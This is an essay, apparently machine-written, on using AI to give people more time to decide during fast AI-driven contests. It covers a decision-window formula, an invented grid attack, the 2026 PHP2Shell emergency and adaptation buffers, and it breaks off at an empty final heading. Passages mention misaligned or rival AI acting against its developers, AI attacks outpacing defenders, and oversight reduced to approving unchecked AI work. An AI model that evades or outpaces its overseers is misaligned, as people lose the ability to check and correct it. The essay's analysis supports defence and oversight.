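# Using AI to lengthen decision windows rather than act inside them

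## What a decision window is and why AI competition shortens it

A decision window is the time people have to decide what to do about a threat. Most threats that people can avert show some first sign, and later reach a last moment at which action still helps. The window is the time between those two points, minus the time needed to notice the sign, work out what it means, and carry out the decision.

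AI systems now take part in contests such as cyberattack and defence, military planning and the commercial race to build better AI. The tempo of a contest, meaning the rate at which the sides take actions that the others must answer, can reach machine speed, where no person has time to approve each action. The usual response is to delegate the decision to an AI system, either outright or in effect, by relying on advice that nobody has time to check. Another response is to use AI to give people more time.

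The opponent in such a contest may be a rival AI system, meaning an AI that acts against one's own side. A hostile state or company may run it, or nobody may control it. A misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, can be a rival even inside the company that built it.

### The formula and an invented example

The window can be written as a subtraction:

W = L − (d + a + e)

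L is the time from the first detectable sign to the last moment at which action still helps. The delays are d for detection, a for analysis and e for execution. H is the time the responsible people need to deliberate, which means understanding the situation, consulting and choosing. They can decide only if the decision window, W, is at least H. Separating a from H takes some judgement. Here, analysis turns raw signals into a description of what is happening, and deliberation starts when that description reaches the people who answer for the outcome.

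Nuclear engineers do almost the same calculation. Shalabi's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* starts with the total time until an action stops being beneficial, then subtracts the time spent waiting for a cue, diagnosing the problem and working the controls. Computer security has a similar idea called "time-based security", which Schwartau introduced informally in 1999. Farhang and Grossklags's *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) turned it into a game-theoretic model that compares how long a system withstands an attack with how long its defenders take to detect and react. Both versions count the human choice as part of diagnosis or reaction. Keeping H separate makes it easier to see which delays a faster machine could remove and which come from people.

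In an invented example, intruders enter the control network of a power grid, and operators can prevent lasting damage only if they act within 40 minutes of the first detectable sign. Detection takes 10 minutes, analysis 15 and execution 5, which leaves a decision window of 10 minutes, but the people responsible need 60 to decide.

If the grid company buys an AI system that halves the analysis time, the window grows to 17.5 minutes. If the system removes every delay, the window is 40 minutes, which is still 20 minutes too short. If engineers instead divide the network into sections that intruders must break into one after another, L increases to 180 minutes, and the window is 150 minutes even with the original slow detection and analysis.

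Faster processing can save no more time than the existing delays take up, which is 30 minutes here. Slowing the harm has no such ceiling, though it has practical limits. Dividing a grid costs money, and more sections may mean more to watch, which could raise a or H again. It makes sense to compare L with H before buying anything, because if L is shorter than H, no speed-up in detection, analysis or execution will give people enough time to decide. In the example, L has to be at least 60 minutes even if processing is instant, and 90 with the current delays.

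Treating H as a fixed number is a simplification, because the same people respond faster at some times than at others. Shalabi gives a formula for the chance that a control-room crew fails to respond in time: 1 − Φ(ln(T/T½)/σ), where T is the time available, T½ is the crew's median response time, σ is the spread of response times on a logarithmic scale, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The last column below uses this formula with W for T, H for T½ and an invented σ of 0.5.

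| Change to the invented grid | L (min) | d + a + e (min) | W (min) | Chance that people do not finish deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 10 | over 99% |
| Analysis time halved | 40 | 22.5 | 17.5 | about 99% |
| All delays removed | 40 | 0 | 40 | about 79% |
| Network divided | 180 | 30 | 150 | about 3% |

If the window W equals the median deliberation time H, people have only even odds of deciding in time, so W must be well above H for them to decide reliably. The percentages deserve little weight because the method rests on correlations between time and reliability in plant operation, and officials arguing over whether to black out a city would probably vary much more in how long they take than a trained crew. Even for trained crews, timing is hard enough to predict that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has funded work on how to estimate the probability that a task takes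 longer than the time available.

### Windows in real incidents

The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, gives a rough check on the invented delays. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified to Congress that an employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 in the morning and a control-centre supervisor ordered a halt. Employees began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed it along all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10. Executing the shutdown took about 15 minutes, three times the invented figure, and started nearly an hour after the note was found. A ransom note is also a late sign of an attack, because attackers leave it when they want the victim to know.

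Grids can fail much faster than the one in the example. On 28 April 2025, a cascade of failures cut power to all of Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, which cites the final investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The cause was poor voltage management, with no attacker involved. ENTSO-E timings reported by EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, show that generators with 2.2 gigawatts of output dropped out over 20 seconds from 12:32:57, and that the alternating-current lines to France were also lost by 12:33:21. People can't deliberate in 24 seconds, so either automatic equipment acts or engineers have dealt with the weakness beforehand.

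A window can be negative even when L runs to days. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security breaches and found 150 hacking or malware incidents with an exact time to discovery, which averaged about 198 days. Only five incidents had an exact figure for how long the thieves took to get data out, ranging from two days to two months. In the four of those that also had an exact discovery time, the thieves got the data out before the breach was discovered. One victim lost data after 2 days and found out after 15, so d exceeded L before any analysis had begun. Five old incidents are very little evidence, and Farhang and Grossklags call the comparison preliminary, but cases like these explain why security advice has concentrated on speed. A 2000 article in Times Higher Education gave the rule that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. It called protection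 unmeasurable and recommended relying on it less by speeding up the other two. That is sound advice for the victim with the 15-day delay, who would have had a day to act after finding the intruder on day one. It stops working once the delays are small and L is still too short.

Some delays have little to do with information. Farhang and Grossklags open with a co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014, told ground control, and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8:00 on weekdays, so a better warning system would not have helped.

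### How rival AI shortens the window

The most direct effect is on L. People running an attack often pause to read a result, ask a colleague or sleep. An AI system that carries out the same steps without stopping makes the last useful moment come sooner. It may also hide its early steps better, which would shorten L further by delaying the first detectable sign.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when both sides use machines to find weaknesses and respond to each other's moves, damage may spread before the defenders understand what is happening. They see a similar danger in military uses of AI that cut the time for verification and political judgment. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no measurements, and they note that automation can also favour the defender, depending on what each side can do.

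Delays grow when many problems arrive at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and points out that a system able to handle any single disturbance can still fail when many arrive together, as when a missile defence can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand at once. An AI system that opens many attacks in parallel would therefore raise d and a while lowering L. This doesn't require superhuman intelligence, and Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through AI behaviour far below that level.

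Competition also shortens the decision window when there is no attack, because a company that pauses to think falls behind one that does not. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) traces this pressure inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. The paper uses "handoff" to mean the step-by-step delegation of AI research and development to AI agents. Its argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process engineers have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Anthropic reports that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would make a session five times shorter. As the other steps get faster, the remaining human steps take up a larger share of the total time, so removing each one yields a bigger gain than removing the one before.

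The same arithmetic applies to the grid example, where machine delays make up only part of the time that people lack, so removing them helps only so much. Human deliberation is the largest delay left in the race between companies, so removing it saves the most time. If an attacker's operation contained as much waiting as those coding sessions (an assumption for illustration), automation would cut the divided grid's 180 minutes to 36 and its decision window to 6.

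The effect on oversight is already large. Pistillo and colleagues report, from Anthropic's figures, that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50. They argue that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers to either approve the work without properly checking it or hand the review to more AI. People still make consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating those too.

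Ordinary governance seems to be under the same pressure. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of responsible-AI work, links competitive pressure to shorter governance timelines. Consultation across disciplines and risk assessment take a long time, and the people involved need as much time as before but get less.

### The three choices

When a decision window is shorter than the time needed to deliberate, decision-makers can delegate the decision, let the opportunity to act pass, or lengthen the window.

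A company can delegate a decision openly, for example by authorising software to disconnect a substation, but delegation can also happen without anyone choosing it. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers, a system's support starts to function as "delegated judgement" once it routinely delivers proposals that fit a manager's time limits and come with a plausible justification. The emergency medicine studies reviewed in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to look at a case before consulting it. They also found that people with enough time afterwards evaluated the advice better and followed it less blindly. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that approval becomes largely formal unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome.

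Some delegation to a machine is hard to avoid in a 24-second cascade. Careful delegation gives the machine an action envelope, a set of actions that an accountable person defines in advance and the machine may take without asking. But a machine that responds in time can still respond wrongly. Chin and colleagues cite the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

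Letting the opportunity to act pass is often reasonable when people can repair the harm afterwards. Restoring power after the Iberian blackout took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. An operator facing a loss of that kind might sensibly wait rather than act on a poor guess. The choice becomes much harder when the harm is permanent. A nuclear attack may leave leaders only minutes to decide. Under a policy of launch on warning, they would use those minutes to fire their own weapons, after detecting the attack but before it lands.

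The third choice has a long history in nuclear engineering. According to the scope listed on GlobalSpec, a standard on operator response times gives criteria for whether operators may perform a safety action themselves or whether the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. It also covers design changes that remove the need for otherwise required automation. Engineers can therefore design plants to allow for human decisions. Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009), in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, simulated three kinds of accident in a two-loop pressurised-water reactor, including a loss of coolant in which operators must start the auxiliary feedwater by hand. They looked for the latest time an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, and found that the time available exceeded the time the action needed. This precedent is limited because a competitor,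 unlike a reactor, can study the people making the decision and look for ways to shorten L.

### The case for using AI to lengthen it

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the broadest argument for using AI to lengthen decision windows. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can get through the arrival of advanced AI. The paper argues that people should deliberately speed up AI applications that help with existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and it identifies three groups of these applications. Forethought does not use the window formula, but its examples fit the formula's terms quite well.

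Epistemic applications help people see what is coming and judge what is true. A good forecasting system gives the first usable sign of a problem earlier, which raises L, while reliable automated fact-checking lowers a. Coordination applications help groups reach and keep agreements. Negotiation tools could shorten the haggling that makes up much of H, and automated treaty verification lowers d by revealing violations sooner. If such tools let competitors agree to go slower, they also raise L. The last group targets particular risks. Stronger information security slows the spread of powerful models, which raises L, and monitoring for dangerous pathogens lowers d. Screening that stops someone from making a virus prevents the emergency entirely.

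Forethought expects companies to build many of these tools eventually, but argues that the order in which they arrive matters. When AI improves quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before or after the dangerous one it counters. If a tool that finds software flaws is due in June and a tool that repairs them in August, speeding up the repair tool by three months means it arrives first. Forethought suggests curating training data for the tasks that matter, building benchmarks, persuading whoever controls computing power to spend it on protective work, and removing practical obstacles such as a bad interface or a lack of trust among users. One group can usually do these things alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need wide agreement.

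The main measures for lengthening a decision window act on different terms:

| Measure | What it involves | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Changing a system in advance so that an attack is less likely to succeed, takes longer or does less lasting harm | Raises L |
| Adaptation buffer | The policy researcher Helen Toner's term for the period between a capability's first appearance in leading AI models and its wide availability | Supplies an L of months or years; faster repairs lower e |
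| Earlier warning | Reading existing signals sooner, or picking up signs that nobody could see before | Lowers d; new signs raise L |
| Faster analysis | Using AI to interpret signals | Lowers a |
| Monitoring of rivals | Watching what rival systems and projects are doing | Lowers d; can raise L by exposing preparations |
| Circuit breaker | A rule agreed in advance that halts or slows activity automatically when it crosses a set limit | Raises L |
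| Automated defence inside an action envelope | Letting a machine take pre-approved holding actions | Lowers e; raises L if the action delays the harm |

Forethought supports its case with reasoning and examples rather than measured speed-ups. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that market forces may swamp a deliberate effort to speed up a tool, or that the tool may be obsolete before it matters, as deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete. Forethought replies that even a short-lived speed-up can be worth having if it comes at a crucial time. Speeding up an application might also speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this effect is small for tools such as those for negotiation, but potentially significant for automated research, where progress in one area can spill into another. Coordination tools could also help a small group gain and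 hold power, and tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

Being able to act alone is an advantage against an opponent who refuses to cooperate, even if a rival that speeds up can remove some of the time gained. Which tools to build first depends on whether L exceeds H. If it does, better detection and analysis may be all that people need, and companies have commercial reasons to supply both. If L is shorter, these tools cannot give people enough time to decide, so the effort has to go into slowing the harm or making its first signs visible sooner.

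## Hardening systems so that attacks take longer to do lasting harm

Much of software hardening consists of removing flaws before an intruder can use them. Someone has to find a flaw, confirm it is real, and write, test and distribute a patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and it helps confirm and patch them. Choosing between patches, distributing them and installing them still depend heavily on people.

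### What AI systems can do alone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in 2025, to test how well programs called "cyber-reasoning systems" could find and patch software flaws without human help. The systems worked on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and produced accepted patches for 68%. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws and patched 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

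Planting flaws lets organisers count misses, which they can't do with real flaws because nobody knows how many there are. At least 20 of the 63 planted flaws were not fixed. The 18 real flaws are better evidence that the systems are useful, since the software's developers had overlooked them.

Ghanem cites an older test of 40 professional hacking puzzles, in which AI agents working alone solved only those that the fastest human competitors had solved within 11 minutes. Later systems can help with much harder work. By August 2026, researchers working with AI had built an attack on PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites, through a weakness that PHP's developers had noticed two years earlier but had not found a way to exploit.

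### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The attack involved two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, either of which could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers, explains both in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In the first, a request that hit PHP's per-request memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP might later treat as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request could then use.

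A developer first noticed the memory problem in 2024 while fixing an issue that outside auditors had found in PHP. The security team could imagine an attack but found no way to carry one out. It also could not agree on a repair, because the options would break older code, create new ways to crash a server or force changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus, and few people knew that part of PHP well, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

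An AI system can write five patches in an hour, but someone still has to decide whose software will break. AI might have helped indirectly by adapting the extensions, since coordinating those changes made one option look impossible.

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to otherwise restricted models. On 11 August Calif reported a way to run code on PHP servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. This demonstration ended the deadlock, and the repair became the Foundation's top priority. The patches came out 71 days after the reports. Discovery took only 12 of the 83 days between the start of Calif's audit and the patches, so instant discovery would have shortened the process by only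 about a seventh.

Faster discovery also means more work for the few people who confirm reports. Between 1 July and 21 October, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team validate reports and group those with a common cause. But Daubois (2026), a member of the team, explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until someone on the team has read it and tried to reproduce it.

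A patch that passes tests against the known attack may still leave the system open to similar ones. On 19 November PHP released fixes for seven more critical vulnerabilities, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of those vulnerabilities resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

AI testing can miss such gaps if the tester resembles the author. Ghanem gives a formula for the chance P that a flaw gets past both a builder and a tester:

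P = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given task, t is the chance that the tester misses it, and E is the average over all tasks. Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two tend to fail on the same tasks. In an invented example, a fifth of tasks are hard. The builder introduces a flaw in half of the hard tasks, the tester misses half of those flaws, and neither fails on easy tasks. Each has an average failure rate of 10%, so flaws would survive in 1% of tasks if the two failed independently, but they survive in 5% because both fail only on the hard tasks.

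Two models from the same family share much of their training data, so they are likely to have trouble with the same problems. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this effect across building, defending and testing together, but he cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A different model, a conventional code analyser or a mathematical proof can reduce the overlap for the kinds of error it covers.

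PHP's developers gave the fix to large hosting companies and distributors under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until the public release. Krazit attributes the secrecy to how quickly current AI models can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept spreading after it deleted the original, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP brought its release forward by a day. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, as EconoTimes reported in *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

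Early on 21 October, before the public release, the software distributor Chainguard shipped the fix to its own users. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the repaired software while everyone else waited for the fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by pointing to reports of attacks. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. In a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon later described attempts by what looked like several groups between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC that morning. This gives Lorenc's worry some support, although Amazon could not tell whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real server.

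| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the memory problem |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the same root cause |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin circulating |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several attack programs |
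| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the patches |
| 22 October, 00:30 | Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, completes its emergency maintenance |
| 25 October | The security firm Dream finds traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical vulnerabilities |

Once the patches were out, installing them became the slow part. That day, operators had to check whether any of their systems used PHP, find a source for the repaired version and confirm that they had received it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig cites the malware-analysis service VirusTotal, which counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Not all of them were necessarily vulnerable, but at least 758,000, about 15%, reported versions that no longer receive patches. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about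 half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

### Whether going offline bought time

Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, according to Greig. McElroy (2026) reports in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that the British government ordered dozens of official sites offline to protect data. Wikimedia switched off several systems until it could patch them safely. Alion (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊*, that security agencies in Britain, the EU and the US advised anyone who could not patch at once to consider doing the same.

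Closing a site to the public gives its operators time to patch it, because outsiders can't attack a server they can't reach. Wikimedia finished its maintenance just under 11 hours after the patches came out. Operators could also reduce the risk by switching off PHP's tracking of uploads and blocking the type of request that carries them. These settings let sites stay open, but a PHP core developer warned that only upgrading would solve the problem.

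It is harder to say how many break-ins the closures prevented. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass attack activity shortly after the release. Most of it seems to have failed. The security company Wiz saw a limited number of attempts and found no public attack program that worked against arbitrary targets. The computer scientist Steve Bagley, as summarised by Tsai, suggests one explanation: the attack must hit the same slot on the server repeatedly, and on a busy site other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits luck and an embargo that largely held.

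Some attacks did succeed. Dream's researchers describe the campaign they found as apparently Chinese and AI-assisted, and its targets included a network with links to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls in four countries, apparently from the same campaign. Firewalls may suit this attack if their web pages get few visitors, though that is a guess. The campaign came to light three days after Wikimedia finished its maintenance.

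The closures therefore probably prevented few break-ins on busy sites, but they could still have been a sensible precaution. If a break-in would do a site a hundred times as much harm as half a day offline, closing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 1%. On 21 October, nobody could have ruled out a risk that high. The question was still open in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

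Some of the disruption lasted well beyond half a day. Manske (2026) recounts in *Pretty Hefty Price* that Wikimedia turned off every volunteer-built tool on its Toolforge service, including those that did not use PHP. Wikimedia restored the PHP tools last, and only those that ran on version 8. SELFHTML, a German reference site for web developers, took its wiki, which ran on PHP 7.0, offline. The wiki came back on a much newer version of its software, according to Langner (2026) in *SELFHTML-Wiki*. Sites like these gained time by closing only because their operators then replaced the old software.

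A rival could also exploit the precaution. The rumours before the release were true, but convincing false ones might lead many sites to go offline without any attack. Going offline is also a poor option for services people need continuously, such as hospital records or power grid controls.

### Slowing an attacker who has broken in

Other measures slow attackers even after a break-in. Giving each program its own permissions creates boundaries inside a single computer, like those in the divided grid. Code run through PHP2Shell had only PHP's permissions on the server, so the attackers combined PHP2Shell with another flaw, in the core of the operating system, to take full control of the 25 servers.

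Extra boundaries help less if they share a weakness. If ten network sections all run the same unpatched version of PHP, one attack program may work on all of them, and an AI system could try it on all ten at once. Using different software in different places avoids this. When Wikimedia started to restore Toolforge, the tools written in languages other than PHP came back first.

Offline backups can make a loss of data temporary instead of permanent, which extends the time in which a response can still help. They don't keep intruders out or undo the theft of data, and they stop offering protection if an intruder stays hidden for long enough. If discovery takes 198 days, the average that Farhang and Grossklags found, a company that keeps only 30 days of backups might find that the intruder had tampered with every copy.

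A manual fallback keeps an essential service running while people decide how to respond to an attack. If staff can run substations by hand, the operators of the invented grid can disconnect the compromised computers and take the 60 minutes they need for that decision. Staff need regular practice, and manual operation may support only part of the normal service.

Pandemic defences can gain time in a similar way. Air filters in schools, offices and trains can remove airborne particles before anyone has detected or identified the pathogen they carry. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person infects three others after five days. Cases then grow a hundredfold in about 21 days. If filters halve transmission, the same growth takes about 57 days, which gives officials about five more weeks to identify the disease and choose a response. Filters do little against infections that spread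 by touch or in homes without filters.

The most ambitious form of software hardening is a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification. A proof that PHP never uses memory after releasing it would have ruled out the flaw involving an earlier request's memory. Some programming languages provide a weaker guarantee that takes less work. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects most code that could misuse memory in this way. Manske used a language model to translate several old PHP tools into Rust instead of repairing them.

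Proofs have taken too much work for most software. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the prospects of advanced AI, predicts that advanced models will increasingly generate code together with proofs. He compares the task to Go because the result is unambiguous: "the proof checks or it doesn't". An AI system can therefore try many times without a person judging each attempt, and people don't need to trust the system that wrote the proof.

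People who rely on a proof about a program still have to trust the specification. If its writers forgot to say that only administrators may delete records, a program that lets anyone delete them can still pass. Ghanem points out that checking code against a specification cannot catch errors in the specification itself, and argues that people must remain responsible for it. A proof also doesn't protect against an employee who hands over a password.

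### Drexler's case for rapid defence

Code with proofs is one part of Drexler's larger argument, which centres on "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. He expects AI to speed up each of these stages, so that a society could build in months or years the defences that would once have taken decades. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he applies this idea to software, supply chains and military defence.

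Drexler argues that defenders with enough implementation capacity could deploy on a scale that makes attacking pointless. A defence that costs twice as much as the attack can still succeed if the defender builds ten times as much of it. Debates about whether technology favours attack or defence usually compare one unit of each, such as the cost of a missile and of the interceptor that stops it. Drexler objects that this assumes both sides deploy at roughly the same scale.

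He does not expect governments to adopt this approach soon. He thinks they will probably keep competing, but nobody in an AI race can be confident of winning, and the growing uncertainty may eventually make a defensive strategy look better. Analysts should therefore prepare detailed plans now, so that governments can carry them out quickly when their view changes. The change could come late, as long as it comes before a crisis.

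The PHP emergency supports part of this. The hosting company DreamHost reported that it had applied the official updates across its entire network, which shows how quickly a large, centrally managed operator can deploy a defence. The many unsupported servers are evidence against the rest, since better design and production do little for a machine that nobody maintains. Drexler expects AI to get around such obstacles by replacing whole processes or bypassing inflexible organisations. Manske's move to Rust is a small example of replacing something instead of patching it, but he owned the tools, and a government can't simply rewrite the software on other people's servers.

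Defences would also take time to put in place once the capacity to build them exists. The same capacity would help attackers, who may need to build much less. Drexler presents his argument as conditional analysis, not a forecast, and its military part relies on rivals deploying defences together and verifying each other's progress. A one-sided build-up might frighten the other side. His case is easier to accept for software, where a defender can remove a flaw without threatening anyone.

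### Whether a defender can close every flaw

A defender has to close every usable flaw in a program, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has ten, and the defender closes each with a probability of 86%, the rate at which the finalists in DARPA's contest found planted flaws. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of closing all ten is about 22%. At 99% per flaw, it rises to about 90%.

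Publishing a patch can make matters worse in the short run, because anyone can compare the old and new code and see what changed. AI speeds up both that comparison and the original search for flaws. Public attention also leads people to examine neighbouring code. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that someone disclosed a related flaw in PHP's handling of upload progress two days after the October patches. The fix came nearly four weeks later.

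The usual reply is that defenders can search their own code first. They can do it before release, when there is nothing yet to attack, and can run every available tool without worrying about being noticed. If the source code is secret, they can also see more of it than outsiders. PHP's defenders lacked that advantage because its code is public, but they had early access to restricted models. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did.

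The reply is stronger if AI systems tend to find the same flaws. A defender who misses three flaws out of ten is still safe from an attacker who would have missed the same three. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, and Wiz reported another way to exploit it within two weeks. Though only one case, this suggests that a defender who uses the best available model can remove many of the flaws that attackers with similar models would find. It also suggests that the defender's head start may be short, because a third team may find the same flaw a month after two others could.

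The first recorded attempt to exploit the PHP flaw came 67 days after the August reports, but defenders needed 71 days to release a patch. The attempt may have failed, and Amazon doesn't know whether the attacker found the flaw independently or got the details from someone else. Even so, the reply holds only if defenders repair flaws about as quickly as they find them. If a fix waits for months while a committee looks for consensus, defenders lose much of the advantage of searching first.

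Sharing a patch early with large operators protects many users at once, but each additional recipient could leak it. If each of 50 recipients independently had a 1% chance of revealing the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Sharing it with fewer operators would reduce this risk but leave more servers exposed on the day of release. Automatic patches ease this trade-off by shortening the period in which attackers know about a flaw that users have not yet fixed. But they require users to trust the supplier, since a bad update would spread just as quickly.

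An attacker on a well-divided system needs a way through every boundary, so one flaw is not enough. If three boundaries each have an independent 20% chance of failing, all three fail less than 1% of the time. A defender can then miss some flaws and still have time to respond.

Searching for vulnerabilities before attackers do helps most with software that someone maintains. It doesn't help with the old PHP versions that will never receive an official patch, where the best options are to replace the software or take it off the network. Even after clearing the existing backlog, defenders need to search each new release before attackers can, because developers keep adding code, some of it written by AI. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine earlier AI models, which found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of them.

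## Using the delay before dangerous capabilities spread

PHP's defenders could search its code with AI models that most attackers could not yet use. A head start like that ends when other developers build equally capable models and let anyone download them. Until then, defenders have an adaptation buffer, which they can use for much more than finding software flaws.

### How a buffer opens and closes

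The delay begins when a leading model first shows a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Training that model takes an enormous computing cluster, so at first only one or two companies have the capability. The cost of matching it then falls as chips and training methods improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

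As the cost falls, more developers can afford to copy the capability. The buffer ends when the capability is widely available, often because someone has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner concludes that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability from terrorists indefinitely. The best models cost more to train each year, so few companies can build them, and those companies are fairly easy to watch. But any given level of capability gets cheaper, and Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who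 owned a large plot of land.

The invented grid's operators had minutes between an intrusion and lasting damage, and could use only the defences they already had. A buffer lasts months or years and comes before the attack, so people can pass budgets, replace equipment and train staff. The same formula applies, with L running from the first clear evidence of the capability to its wide availability, but e includes building things and H may include a parliamentary debate. Five months is short for a hospital that has to replace its network, though long for a software company.

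Toner suggests two ways to make a buffer longer. Limited restrictions can delay wide availability, and better forecasts can let defenders start preparing before the capability exists. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Forecasts matter most for slow defences. If a defence takes 24 months to build and the buffer lasts 6 months, defenders have to start 18 months before any model shows the capability.

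### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

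Anthropic gave several major companies early access. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, name Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the defenders who used a private version to find and patch flaws in their own software. They think these defenders may have needed only a few weeks' lead. The White House reportedly held up a rollout to more firms, and officials cited a shortage of computing power as one important reason.

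Companies with early access also warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. In early June the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later the administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

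A delay of a few weeks can be useful if defenders spend it working with the model. A ban on all access risks stopping that work too, so part of the delay could pass without anyone preparing. Anthropic also said that many openly available models share the vulnerability that prompted the ban. If so, the ban did little to keep that vulnerability from attackers.

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was very short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, both in April. The buffer remained because OpenAI could still monitor its users and ban them, and open-weight developers took longer to catch up.

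### How long the buffer lasted

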